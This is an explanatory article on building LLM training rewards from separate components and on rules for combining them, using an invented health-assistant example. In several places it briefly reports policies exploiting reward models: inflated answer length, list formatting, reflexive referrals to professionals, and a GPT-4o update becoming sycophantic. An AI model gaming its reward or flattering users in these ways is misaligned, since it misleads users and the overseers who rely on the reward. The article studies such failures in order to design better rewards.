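# Building training rewards from separate components, and whether that makes them interpretable

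## Reward functions in training, and what makes one modular

In language model training, a reward function is a procedure that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Reinforcement learning uses these numbers to adjust the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. This stage comes late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate a smaller collection of good answers. The reward then gives the model its first graded signal about the answers it produces itself. The literature calls the model being trained the policy.

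A single reward model is one learned network that gives an answer one overall score, without named parts (many papers call this "monolithic"). A composite reward is computed from several reward components, each of which scores one aspect of the answer, such as whether a calculation is right or whether the advice is dangerous. Composite rewards are now common practice. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes how DeepSeek finished training its reasoning model R1 with rule-based rewards for reasoning and learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety, and how the developers of Qwen 3 finished with a similar mixture.

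People who build rewards from separate parts often claim that this makes the rewards easier to understand. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) present lists of written criteria as a transparent alternative to opaque reward models. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) make much the same case for the whole family of methods in their survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "parts" means, because the word covers quite different constructions. It also depends on what happens to the reward value once training uses it.

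### One round of training

Take, as a running example, an invented assistant that answers health questions. A round of its training goes like this:

1. The training program draws a prompt, say a question from someone who has had a headache for three days and finds that light hurts.
2. The policy generates several answers. Generation involves chance, so they differ: one recommends rest, another asks about fever and a stiff neck, another suggests seeing a doctor and cites a guideline.
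3. The reward function scores each answer.
4. An update to the policy's parameters raises the probability of the answers that did well compared with the rest and lowers the probability of the others.
5. A penalty, which enters the same update, discourages the policy from drifting far from the model it started as.

In symbols, training tries to maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

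where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over the policy's own answers of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to give some answer, that answer costs it $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. The constant $\beta$ sets how expensive drift is.

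The KL penalty exists because reward functions are imperfect. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applied it at every token (a word or piece of a word) to limit over-optimisation, in which the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising but the policy doesn't get better. Some newer recipes leave the penalty out, including those for OLMo 3 and Magistral, two model families from 2025, according to Wang and colleagues. OLMo 3 reportedly did so without over-optimisation or instability. Such recipes need a reward function that is good enough to work without this safeguard.

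The objective contains only the total $r(x,y)$, so the update uses one number per answer, however many components went into it. In the most common current algorithm, every token of the answer gets the same credit. If the headache answer loses points because its citation is broken, the update also lowers the probability of the sentence about seeing a doctor. Over many samples the differences average out and the policy learns which feature mattered, but no single update contains that information.

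### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Where does a learned reward come from? People find it hard to say whether an answer deserves 6.2 or 6.8, and much easier to say which of two answers is better. So developers collect comparisons. In the standard procedure that Wang and colleagues set out, labellers rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the ranking breaks down into pairs (six pairs for four answers, 36 for nine). A network then learns to give each answer a score $r(x,y)$ under the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a gap between two scores into the probability of a choice:

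$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other. A score gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of choices go to the higher-scored answer, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Fitting minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs, which raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones until the predicted odds match the recorded choices.

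The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the data do not determine how a score of 3 on one prompt compares with a 3 on another. This is harmless when the reward model is used alone, but it complicates adding its score to anything else.

The data also don't record why a labeller preferred an answer, so one who chose the headache answer for its accuracy and one who chose it for its kind tone leave identical records. People also often disagree. Anthropic's crowdworkers matched its researchers on roughly 63% of comparisons in a 2022 study that Wang and colleagues summarise. In the same study, a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did worse than chance at predicting which answer was harmless, and one trained only on harmlessness comparisons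 did worse than chance at predicting which was helpful. A model trained on both sets learned both. A single reward model can therefore learn the distinctions that components make explicit, but its output doesn't show them.

### The group-relative advantage

A reward of 0.8 is good news on a hard question and bad news on an easy one. Training algorithms therefore compare each reward with a baseline, and call the difference the advantage. The older standard method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which does without that network and uses the other answers to the same prompt instead:

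$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

with $\mu$ the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards in the group (this $\sigma$ has nothing to do with the function in Bradley-Terry). Suppose four answers to the headache question earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.3, so the advantages come to −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. The update strengthens the last answer and weakens the others.

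If all answers in a group earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The denominator is also zero, so implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) include a small positive constant. In a composite reward, a safety judge that passes all the sampled answers adds the same amount to each. The subtraction removes that amount, so safety has no influence on training for that prompt, whatever its assigned weight.

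Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts whose answers earn nearly the same reward, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. With 16 answers and a right-or-wrong reward, an even split gives advantages of +1 and −1. If 15 are right and one is wrong, the wrong one gets −3.87. OLMo 3 omits the division for this reason, and Magistral divides by the standard deviation of a larger batch.

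### Three kinds of component

Suppose three components score the health assistant. The helpfulness scorer is a network fitted to comparisons with the Bradley-Terry method. The citation check is a few lines of code that test whether the assistant retrieved every source it cites. The safety judge is a second language model with written criteria, such as whether the answer names the warning signs that call for urgent care. Each represents a different kind of component, and the kinds differ in what they take to build and run and in how they fail.

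Program checks take the least computation to run. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used two of them to train its first reasoning model, R1-Zero. An accuracy reward compares the final answer, which the policy has to put in a box, with the known result, and a format reward checks that the reasoning is enclosed in the right tags. The two have equal weight. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. Program checks need answer keys or test cases, which take work to produce, and many questions have none, such as a request to explain migraine, where no program can judge whether the explanation is good.

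A program check is typically too narrow. It measures only what its code tests, and the policy can improve on that while getting worse at related tasks. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an example among its baselines. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on instructions that code can verify raised its score on IFEval, a test of strict format compliance, from 84.0 to 89.4. On the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard, which compares overall answer quality, the score fell from 71.0 to 63.8.

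Learned scorers can judge what code cannot, and *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) lists as an advantage that developers can reuse them across tasks. However, they need human labels. In the experiments of *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a worker took about six minutes and earned $1.65 per example, so the 2,800 examples used to train the reward models cost about $4,600. Clinicians would charge more. Learned scorers usually go wrong by rewarding a feature that happens to accompany good answers in their training data. Gunjal and colleagues give answer length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases as examples. When Zhang and colleagues trained against an off-the-shelf preference model, answers grew until they exceeded the benchmarks' length limits, and the Arena-Hard score dropped to 25.8. Adding a length penalty,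 which is a program check, brought the score back to 71.4.

Judges need no training data. They work from a rubric, a list of written criteria, usually with weights. Chen and colleagues distinguish analytic rubrics, which give each dimension of quality its own graded score, from atomic ones, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. They treat a single overall verdict as a forerunner of the rubric. Someone has to pay for the judge's verdicts at every step of training. Gunjal and colleagues used 7 to 20 criteria and 16 answers per prompt, so a judge that takes the criteria one at a time must give 112 to 320 verdicts before the policy can learn from a single prompt.

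Vague criteria are the main source of error here. Zhang and colleagues contrast two criteria for grading an answer on why water expands when it freezes. If the criterion requires the answer to explain the expansion by hydrogen bonding, the judge only has to find that statement. If it requires "a scientifically accurate explanation", grading depends on the judge's own scientific knowledge, and the verdicts become noisy. The health assistant's safety judge will tend to have a vague criterion unless the rubric for the headache question lists the warning signs for headache.

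### From Sparrow to rubrics

Scoring requirements separately predates the current interest in rubrics. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) built Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind agent that could search the web. They split "helpful, correct and harmless" into 23 short rules, such as a ban on financial advice, and paid people to try to make the agent break a particular rule and record whether it did. They used those records to train a single classifier, which takes a dialogue and the text of a rule and estimates the probability of a violation. The classifier is a learned scorer, but it is also a precursor of the judge because it takes the rule as text. A separate preference model scored general quality. The training reward was the sum of the preference score, the average of the rule scores, and program checks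 for validity and conciseness, with the preference and rule parts first rescaled to a common spread.

Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of the adversarial conversations. Training for preference alone had made the answers more popular but rule violations more frequent, so the rule component did help reduce violations. However, violations did not fall for stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, legal advice or medical advice, and the last of these is a problem for anyone building a health assistant. Glaese and colleagues offered three guesses as to why. Web searches often turned up convincing medical material. The team had also collected less data on all five rules, out of concern for the raters' well-being. Finally, many of the raters behind the preference model had never done the tasks of probing or rating rule violations, so they may have picked answers that broke a rule without knowing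 it.

A year later Wu, Hu and colleagues applied the decomposition to the learned scorers themselves. Annotators marked the faults in long answers by location and type, and three separate networks learned to detect irrelevance in each clause, factual error in each sentence, and missing information in the whole answer. The policy, a small model by present standards, was rewarded with a weighted sum of the scores (0.3, 0.5 and 0.3), each applied at the part of the text it rated. Human judges rated its answers above those of a policy trained on an ordinary preference reward in 30.5% of cases and below them in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. That margin is small, though factual errors fell more clearly. The contribution of the separate categories is also hard to determine, because the method changed the density of the feedback as well. In a companion experiment on toxic language with only one category,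 scoring each sentence instead of the whole text cut toxicity from 0.130 to 0.081.

In 2024, OpenAI introduced rule-based rewards, which used a language model to check short statements about an answer. Gunjal and colleagues then had a stronger language model write a separate rubric for each prompt from a reference answer, covering about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. Their best policies beat those trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench answers are graded with physicians' rubrics, which somewhat favors policies trained on rubrics, so the 7% figure is probably the fairer one. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt worked less well than using tailored rubrics.

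A further comparison, using models trained on HealthBench's own prompts, helps to separate the effect of a rubric's list form from that of the information in it. Training with the plain rating led to a score of 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer but no rubric raised this to 31.7%. Rubrics written without a reference answer led to 32.0%, and rubrics written from one led to 35.9%, about level with the 34.8% for rubrics written by people. The reference answer alone therefore provides roughly two thirds of the total improvement. The list form adds some more, but much of a rubric's effectiveness comes from the fact that somebody who knew the answer helped write it.

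### Four tests of modularity

Engineers call a system modular when they can work on one part by itself. A reward is modular if someone can specify, test, replace and remove one part without retraining the others. Specifying a part means writing down what it should measure, and testing it means running it alone on labelled answers and counting the mistakes. These criteria cover only the reward. The policy needs new training after any change to the reward, and whether it then changes only in the intended respect is a separate question that is harder to answer.

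The tests come apart when one applies them to constructions that people call modular, or might:

| Construction | Specify | Test | Replace | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scorers, added together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several output heads on one shared network | Yes | Yes | Only while the shared layers stay frozen | Yes |
| A rubric that one judge applies item by item | Yes | Yes | Yes for an item; a new judge affects them all | Yes |
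| An ensemble of copies trained for the same target | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One judge with a long general instruction | In part | No | Wording only | Wording only |

Separate scorers do best on these tests, and the three networks of Wu and colleagues show the benefits. Each network's accuracy can be measured separately: 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for facts, and 70.9% on pairs for completeness. The overall preference model got only 57.2% of its pairs right, and that figure doesn't show which kind of fault it was missing. Wu and colleagues also removed each network in turn and trained again. But the specifications still depend on each other. Annotators looked for factual errors only in text they had not already marked as irrelevant, so redefining irrelevance also changes what the factuality scorer should learn.

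When a reward model has several heads on one network, a shared body processes the answer and small final layers turn the result into separate scores. ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model with a named output for each of several qualities, is a well-known example. Whether one score can be retrained without affecting the others depends on whether the body's weights change. Glaese and colleagues froze the lower 64 layers of Sparrow's network and trained only the last 16 for each reward model. They did this mainly to save memory, but it also let them retrain the preference model without changing the rule classifier. The classifier's 23 rules all share its trained layers, however, so adding data on medical advice means retraining the network that also scores insults.

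How modular a rubric reward is depends more on how the judge applies the rubric than on its text. Zhang and colleagues have the judge grade each item in a separate call, which reduces interference between items and produces verdicts that a physician could check. Gunjal and colleagues compared item-by-item grading with asking the judge for a single rating based on the whole rubric. The single rating produced better policies overall. They found the item-by-item sum more interpretable but brittle, with weights that are difficult to tune. They tested one small policy with one judge and hand-set weights, so the result doesn't prove a general trade-off, but it does mean we can't assume that a more modular reward will train an equally good policy.

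Unlike the other designs, an ensemble has parts that can be separated but don't have separate meanings. Suppose five networks learn from the same comparisons with different random starting points, and training uses the average of their scores. A developer can test, swap or drop any of the networks. But all five have the same target, so the developer can't specify them separately, and a low score from one network doesn't show what was wrong with the answer.

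A long general instruction ("rate this answer for accuracy, safety, clarity and tone") has the reverse problem. The criteria are readable in the wording, and anyone can delete the word "tone" without retraining anything. But the judge returns only one number, so in practice this is a single reward model with an editable description. There is no separate safety score to compare before and after the deletion, and so no way to confirm that safety was unaffected.

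Modularity is therefore a matter of degree, and it can vary within one reward. In the health assistant, the citation check passes every test, and the safety judge passes if it grades item by item. The helpfulness scorer passes when treated as a unit, but it is a single reward model trained on people's choices, with no record of their reasons. If those people liked answers with citations, the helpfulness score will still reward citing after the citation check is deleted. Sparrow's preference raters may have favoured answers that broke the rules, in which case its preference score rewarded some of what its rule score penalised. How much the overlap matters depends on how strongly the helpfulness score affects the total.

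## Rules for combining components into one training signal

A combination rule is the formula that turns an answer's component scores into the number that training uses. Suppose the health assistant has written three answers to the headache question, and its components have scored them from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Helpfulness ($h$) | Citation ($c$) | Safety ($s$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 |
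| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.95 | 0 | 0.9 |

Answer A is thorough and well sourced, but it tells the person to sleep it off. B names the warning signs and offers little else. C gives the best advice of the three and cites a guideline that the assistant never retrieved. Four common rules rank them differently:

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $0.6h+0.2c+0.2s$ | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 | A |
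| Product | $h\,c\,s$ | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0 | B |
| Minimum | $\min(h,c,s)$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | B |
| Sum with a safety gate | the same sum if $s\ge 0.5$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.75 | C |

The scores are the same in every row, so the rule alone determines which answer training reinforces most. Choosing a rule is therefore a value judgement. Under the sum, enough helpfulness makes up for dangerous advice, whereas under the product or the minimum, one citation of an unretrieved source cancels out even the best advice. A reader could not work out either consequence from the definitions of the three components.

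### Sums, products, minimums and gates

The weighted sum, $R=\sum_k w_k r_k$, lets one component compensate for another at a fixed rate. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.6 and safety 0.2, one point of helpfulness offsets three points of safety. Suppose answer A scores 0.3 higher than answer B on helpfulness and 0.6 lower on safety. A gains 0.18 and loses 0.12, so it gets the higher reward. The rule assumes that this rate holds everywhere, including at the bottom of the safety scale. The rate also depends on the units, since doubling every helpfulness score has the same effect as doubling its weight. Adding a constant to one component doesn't affect how answers compare, because it changes every answer's reward equally.

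The product, $R=\prod_k r_k$, has the opposite sensitivities. Doubling one component's scores doubles every total and keeps the ranking the same, but adding a constant to them can reverse it. This rules out raw Bradley-Terry scores, because their zero is arbitrary and they are often negative, so two bad scores would multiply into a good one. Weights have to be exponents, $\prod_k r_k^{w_k}$. With the same weights as before, B still leads A, but only by 0.70 to 0.68.

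A product of pass-or-fail components also gives no reward for partial success, so a policy that gets the format right and the answer wrong scores the same as one that gets both wrong. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained small models with the product and with the sum, and found that neither was consistently better. On science questions, scored for accuracy and required format, the product did better than the sum with one 1.5-billion-parameter model (44.4 against 41.4 overall) and worse with another (54.3 against 63.2). On a test of tool use, 88% of outputs had the right format with the product and only 64% with the sum, while accuracy by the benchmark's own standard was about 51% for both.

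Taking the minimum puts the strictest requirement on the scales because it compares scores directly, so a helpfulness score of 0.6 has to be as bad as a safety score of 0.6. It also trains on only one component at a time, the lowest. Raising B's safety from 0.8 to 1 doesn't change the reward while its helpfulness stays at 0.6.

A gate, or veto, gives the rest of the reward only if one component reaches a threshold $t$. It suits requirements that high scores on other components should not offset. The drawback is that the reward jumps at the threshold. If $t = 0.5$, safety scores of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to very different rewards, while scores of 0.05 and 0.49 lead to the same one, so the policy gets no credit for becoming less dangerous until it reaches the threshold. If every sampled answer to a prompt fails, they all get a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from the prompts on which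 it is least safe.

### When adding is legitimate

Decision theorists call the condition for adding scores additive independence. It holds if a person's preferences between gambles depend only on each attribute's probabilities considered separately. Gambles are relevant because a policy randomly samples its answers and training maximises the average reward.

Suppose a reward scores advice on whether it is safe and whether it includes a genuine citation. One policy gives safe, cited advice half the time and dangerous, uncited advice the other half. A second policy gives safe, uncited advice half the time and dangerous, cited advice the other half. Both are safe half the time and cite half the time, so every weighted sum gives them the same average reward. A weighted sum is therefore appropriate only if the designers are indifferent between the two policies.

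A weighted sum cannot represent a component whose value depends on another component. A genuine citation, for example, lets the reader check sound advice but makes dangerous advice more convincing. Suppose a safe answer is worth 1 with a citation and 0.8 without, and a dangerous answer is worth −0.3 with a citation and 0 without. If half of a policy's answers are safe and half are dangerous, it averages 0.5 when it cites sources only in the safe ones and 0.25 when it cites them only in the dangerous ones. A weighted sum of safety and citation scores can't reproduce these values, because the citation would need a weight of +0.2 in safe answers and −0.3 in dangerous ones. Any positive weight rewards the policy for adding citations to dangerous answers.

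Adding an interaction term fixes the formula. When $s$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1, $0.8s-0.3c+0.5sc$ gives all four values. A cruder fix is to give the citation reward only when the answer is safe. With either fix, the value of a citation depends on the safety score, so the separate components lose some of the simplicity that made them attractive.

### Limits on the average

Another option is to maximise one component while holding another within a limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues did this for language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023), with a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a separate cost model $c$ for harm. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the problem and its working form are

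$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\ \ \text{s.t.}\ \ \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d,\qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda\,(c(x,y)-d)\big]$$

where $d$ is the limit and $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of a unit of cost. The second expression is a weighted sum whose weight changes during training. When the average cost exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harm becomes more expensive; when the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, updates the logarithm of $\lambda$ so that the price stays positive, estimates the current cost with a moving average, and divides the combined signal by $1+\lambda$ to keep its size steady.

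Setting a limit on cost requires a scale with a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone don't provide. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that Safe RLHF also uses a safe or unsafe label for each answer. An extra term in the fitting objective pushes the cost above 0 for unsafe answers and below 0 for safe ones.

Dai and colleagues first required every possible answer to satisfy the constraint, but that is very hard to guarantee, so they limited the average cost instead. This makes a large difference in the running example. Let the reward be $0.6h+0.2c$, which gives 0.74 for A and 0.57 for C. Let the cost be $1-s$, which gives 0.8 for A and 0.1 for C, and set the limit at 0.5. Ignoring the KL penalty, the best policy writes the dangerous answer A about 57% of the time and C the rest, whereas a gate at the same limit would never reward A. The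 policy's average cost is exactly 0.5, and its average reward is 0.67, compared with 0.57 for always writing C. The multiplier settles at 0.243, the safety weight at which A and C tie.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that even the limit on the average cost comes without a formal guarantee that the trained model meets it, and works towards a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. A 2026 method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). With more than two components, developers can keep one primary objective and set a minimum for each of the others. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies this approach.

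Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) instead used constraints to stop each reward model's score from rising past the point where a higher score no longer means a better answer. Each component has its own multiplier, and training aims to reach this target score without passing it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which reimplements the method, notes that the original keeps the multipliers between −1 and 1, so a component above its target can count against an answer. To find the targets, the reimplementation trains policies without a KL penalty and plots their scores against a more trusted "gold" evaluator. The method therefore needs a trusted measure of quality, at least while the targets are being set.

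### Adding log-sigmoids

If the product's trouble with learned scorers is their arbitrary zero, one remedy is to fix the zero with a reference answer. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call an answer good on a component if labellers would prefer it to that component's reference. They then use

$$R(x,y)=\sum_k \log\sigma\big(r_k(x,y)-r_k^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

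Each $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that the answer beats the reference. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so $R$ is the log-probability that the answer is good on every component. If the 0-to-1 scores in the running example were such probabilities, this rule would rank B first, as the product does. The derivation assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, people's judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent.

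Their example shows how this differs from adding raw scores. One answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties. Another has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. Their raw scores add up to the same total (4.39), so training on that total favours neither. The first answer has an 81% chance of being good on both properties and the second about 45%, so training on the transformed sum raises the odds of the first answer over the second by a factor of about 1.8 (when the KL penalty's coefficient is 1).

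The transformation also flattens the top of each scale. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference multiplies an answer's odds by 10 under raw scores and by 1.01 under transformed ones. A learned scorer hardly distinguishes such answers, so raw scores reward differences that are mostly noise.

The references, rather than weights, set the balance between components. If the reference for one component is low, answers soon count as good enough on it, and training shifts to the others. For harmlessness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and used the 85th percentile of their scores, though they chose lower references when training for both properties. The log-sigmoid without a prompt-specific reference did worse than the raw score.

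They tested the rule with small reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and a small version of PaLM 2 as the policy. The rule did better than the best of nine weighted sums, both in reinforcement learning and when they picked the highest-scoring of up to 191 samples. Picking samples involves little reward hacking, so the gain there probably comes from the combination rule itself. In separate runs with one reward each, the transformation reduced two shortcuts: formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional, which a health assistant could easily learn to do.

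### Effective weight

A component's stated weight multiplies its scores, but training responds to differences between answers' scores. The component's effective weight, which is its stated weight times the standard deviation of its scores, is therefore a better measure of its influence. A component with a stated weight of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an effective weight of 0.04. One with a stated weight of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4 has an effective weight of 0.08, so it influences training twice as much despite having a quarter of the stated weight.

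Answers A, B and C show the same effect. The spread of their scores is 0.155 for helpfulness, 0.471 for citation and 0.309 for safety, which gives effective weights of 0.093, 0.094 and 0.062. Citation has slightly more influence than helpfulness, despite having a third of its stated weight, because a check that returns 0 or 1 has a large spread whenever the answers differ on it.

The spread of each component's scores changes as the policy learns. Once every sampled answer cites properly, the citation check gives them all the same score, and the other components gain influence. Adding a component reduces the influence of the others. OpenAI gave this as a likely reason why its April 2025 update to GPT-4o became sycophantic. Effective weights also don't account for overlap between components, such as a helpfulness scorer that favours citations.

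### Normalising each component first

A natural response is to put every component on the same spread before adding. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a method from NVIDIA published in January 2026, do this within each group of answers. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards first and normalises only the total. GDPO normalises each reward separately, adds the results, and normalises again over the whole batch:

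$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Their argument starts with the smallest case, two answers scored on two rewards that are each 0 or 1, so an answer's total can be 0, 1 or 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the two totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. (These figures use the sample standard deviation; the formula given earlier for GRPO would make them −1 and +1.) An answer that scores higher on both rewards therefore gets no more reinforcement than one that scores higher on only one. GDPO gives ±0.71 when the answers differ on one reward and ±1.41 when one answer scores higher on both.

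In this case GRPO still ranks the two answers correctly, but it loses how much this prompt should count compared with others. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would restore that, but when Liu and colleagues tried it on a tool-calling task, the resulting model never produced the required format. They also give an example with three answers, where the first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1). Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no signal. They claim that GDPO does, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards are negatives of each other and sum to zero.

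Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *BalCapRL*, which trains image captioners on precision, coverage and language quality. GRPO gives two reward combinations the same training signal if they have the same total, while GDPO, which normalises each component separately, generally does not. Whether GRPO's behaviour is a defect depends on what the weights mean. If a designer has decided that a point of precision is worth a point of coverage, equal totals should count equally, and GDPO breaks that rule by changing the components' relative value from prompt to prompt. If the weights only express rough priorities, GDPO reflects them better, because it gives each component that varies the same spread before weighting.

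In the running example, A has the highest advantage of the three answers under the plain sum. With GDPO and the same weights, the advantages are +0.18 for A, −0.59 for B and +0.41 for C, so C has the highest. Normalisation is therefore part of the combination rule, and the weights alone don't determine which answer ranks first.

In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, GDPO usually did modestly better than GRPO. Over five tool-calling runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. For mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on AIME, a hard competition, was 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. GRPO training also began to deteriorate after about 400 steps. The model scored 29.8% before this training,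 so GDPO mostly preserved accuracy while making answers much shorter. In a coding experiment with three rewards, the two methods had similar pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

Lowering a weight often had very little effect. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at 0.25. Shortening an answer is much easier than solving a hard problem, so even a weak reward is enough to make answers shorter. A component's effect therefore depends on how easy the behaviour is to learn as well as on its effective weight.

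A gate worked better. They paid the length reward only for correct answers, which also respects the fact that a short wrong answer is worth nothing. These are the AIME results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Plain length reward, GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Plain length reward, GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Gated length reward, GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
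| Gated length reward, GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the gate in place, lowering the length weight also steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as expected. Ye and colleagues use a similar gate in captioning, where a policy can raise coverage by writing too much and precision by writing too little. They give the language-quality reward only if the caption's length is within set bounds relative to a reference caption.

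### When performance outbids safety

Under GDPO, answer A still has a positive advantage in the running example. Its safety score is by far the worst of the three, but its helpfulness and citation scores more than make up for it, so the update makes the dangerous answer more likely. Separate normalisation changes how much a safety violation counts against an answer, but high scores on other components can still outweigh it.

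In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to letting good performance offset a serious violation. They train an agent that talks with simulated dementia patients, and a separate judge checks each conversation for serious violations, such as endorsing something unsafe. If the judge finds one, a fixed $-\lambda$ replaces the conversation's performance advantage at every turn, however well the agent did otherwise. Because this penalty is applied to the advantage after normalisation, it still discourages violations when every conversation in the group contains one, unlike a gate on the reward. Song and colleagues claim that a conversation with a violation always ranks below every conversation without one, but this requires $\lambda$ to exceed 5, since their formula adds five performance terms that can each fall to −1.

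In tests on 200 held-out scenarios, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model committed violations in 22.4% of conversations. GRPO reduced this to 11.5% and GDPO to 7.6%. Adding only the veto to GDPO reduced the violation rate to 2.8%, while caregiving quality fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72. The full method, which also rewards each turn that calms the patient, reached 2.1% violations and a quality of 0.82. Without the veto, the full method had the same quality but 6.8% violations, so the veto accounts for most of the safety gain over GDPO but not the quality gain. A language model judged both safety and quality, though it came from a different family than the judge used in training.

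### Weights from data

Designers who don't trust their own weights can estimate them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten safety rules. For each rule they computed the entropy of its ratings, $H_k=-\sum_z p_k(z)\log p_k(z)$, where $p_k(z)$ is the share of answers with rating $z$. Entropy is zero when all ratings are the same and highest when they are spread evenly. Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the answer that people had preferred, with a correlation of −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. ENCORE therefore sets

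$$w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

with $\tau=2$ as the default. On the safety part of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, this scored 88.5%. Equal weights scored 85.5%, and a trained gating network that sets the weights for each prompt, as ArmoRM does, scored 86.0%. Nearly all of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. Li and colleagues didn't train a policy with the resulting reward.

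Low entropy is an unreliable sign of quality. A rule that gives every answer the same rating has zero entropy, so it receives the largest weight even though it contributes nothing. A rule that rates half of all answers 1 and half 0, and is always right, gets 71% of that weight. The supporting theorem doesn't rule this out, because it describes a maximally entropic rule as one that fails to rate correct answers higher, which is a matter of accuracy rather than entropy. Low entropy may still correlate with quality in the rules people actually write.

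Data can show how well each rule predicts people's choices, but not how much safety should count relative to helpfulness, unless one accepts that the labellers' choices decide this.

### Arrow's theorem and the common scale

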